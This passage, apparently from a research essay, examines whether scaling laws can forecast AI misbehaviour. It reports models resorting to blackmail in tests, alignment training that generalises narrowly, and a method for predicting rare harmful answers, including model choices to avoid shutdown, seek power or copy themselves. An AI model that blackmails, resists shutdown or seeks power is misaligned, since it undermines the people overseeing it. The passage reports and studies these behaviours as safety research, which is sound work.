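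In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues report how often these models misbehave, but not their losses or general benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) provides some evidence on general ability. In that study, Claude trained other models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy, and found fixes for all ten that improved scores on the target benchmarks without degrading capabilities.

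But an improvement on one test may not carry over to others. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training examples. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, states that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

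This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues present the methods that generalized best of the many they tried. But it means that a developer who forecasts one safety score should not assume the forecast applies to safety in general.

### Keeping the recipe fixed

A defender of two-stage prediction can accept all these results, because each comes from a change in the training text or the post-training, and a developer can keep both fixed. The developer would train models of several sizes on the same text, give them identical post-training, measure how often each shows the behavior, and fit those rates against the base models' losses. The developer would then use the fitted curve to predict how often a larger model trained the same way would show the behavior.

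This answers the logical objection. It would also let a developer fit one curve for models trained with a data filter and one for models trained without it, to see whether the filter's benefit is likely to grow or shrink with scale. O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues each trained models of only one size, so their results can't show how the benefit changes with scale. Tice and colleagues cite earlier evidence that pretraining influences behavior more strongly in larger models and with more data.

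Two other findings suggest that behavior may be fairly regular when enough conditions stay fixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong runs that kept the model better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. However, that loss is from fine-tuning, and finding no exceptions in one task is limited evidence. In its work on automated researchers, Anthropic found that the best method it tested remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger. Some post-training effects therefore persist through a modest increase in model size, but this does not show that the rate of misbehavior follows a curve.

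In practice, it is hard to decide what "identical" means for models of different sizes. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or 1% of the training text. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the same documents would make up only 0.04%, and keeping the share at 1% would take 150 billion tokens. Fixing the amount and fixing the share could lead to different curves, and the researchers leave open whether a fixed amount is enough. The same question arises for post-training, where Canale found that the number of examples needed to correct a behavior can change differently from the compute.

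The second stage also takes more work than it does for exams. Bhagia and colleagues could test their checkpoints without further training, but forecasting how a finished model will behave requires post-training each checkpoint first. In Tice and colleagues' setup, the first part of post-training used about 4 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the pretraining amount. Repeating that part for ten checkpoints would add about 7% to the run's training compute, and repeating it for a hundred would add over 70%.

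The problem of thresholds also arises here, because small models may be unable to show the behavior at all. Tice and colleagues used simple two-option questions because their models lacked the skills for realistic tests with tools and long tasks. A developer can measure whether a small model picks the answer that describes sabotage, but not whether it would carry out sabotage it cannot plan.

Developers often change the recipe because they have seen bad behavior. Anthropic revised its safety training after finding that Claude 4 models would resort to blackmail in tests, adding documents, conversations and reinforcement learning tasks. A curve fitted to models trained the old way would have predicted how the next model would behave without those improvements, not how the released model would behave. Such a forecast could still be useful as a warning of what will happen if nothing changes.

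### Behaviors too rare to appear in a test

Even with a fixed recipe, small models' tests don't help predict a behavior that never appears in them. Suppose a model misbehaves on one query in 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of detecting this, so models of every size would probably show no misbehavior in testing. Yet a product that receives a billion queries a day would misbehave about 10,000 times each day.

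Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with this by extrapolating over the number of queries instead of model size. A model that refuses a request once may comply if asked again, so for each query they estimate the probability p that an answer shows the unwanted behavior. If the behavior is one specific harmful answer, −ln p is the model's loss on that answer, which can be computed in a single pass through the model.

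Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest p. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher ψ means a higher risk. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the highest score to expect among n queries grows in a straight line with ln n:

ψ(n) = c + d × ln n

The constants c and d come from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Undoing the conversion gives a power law for the riskiest query:

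−ln p(n) = exp(−c) × n^(−d)

This has the same form as the terms in a scaling law for loss, with the number of queries in place of parameters or tokens. The table shows an invented case in which d is 0.1 and the riskiest of 100 queries succeeds once in a million attempts.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Chance that it produces the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
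| 1,000 | 11.0 | about 1 in 58,000 |
| 10,000 | 8.7 | about 1 in 6,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Many low risks can also add up. If every query has its own probability p_i, the chance that at least one answer shows the behavior is:

1 − Π(1 − p_i)

If a million independent queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

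One test of the method used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. The method forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from the results of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one distribution to all the queries.

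The difference was greater when they forecast how often a query would exceed a level of risk that no test query had reached. The method based on the ten riskiest queries was typically off by a factor of 6 or 7, and the simpler one by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. A model's behavior on typical queries therefore does not reliably predict its worst behavior, which is a reason to doubt forecasts of rare failures based on average loss.

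The method works for dispositions too, at least on multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a health or sales assistant. They asked it to choose between actions that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on questions where that probability had stayed below 50% in the test, which are the ones a developer would most need to forecast.

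These forecasts assume that queries after release resemble those in the test. Attackers who learn from failed attempts and people who find new uses for a model would both break this assumption. The largest extrapolation covered a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase.

Jones and colleagues also need a finished model to test, so their method can help a developer decide whether to release a model but not whether to train it. A developer could try to combine it with two-stage prediction by measuring c and d for models of several sizes and fitting each constant against loss. Small errors in d would then change the forecast a lot. In the invented example, if d were 0.12 instead of 0.10, the riskiest of 100,000 queries would succeed about once in 400 attempts instead of once in 1,000. Jones and colleagues forecast each model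 separately, and nobody has yet shown that these constants change smoothly with scale.
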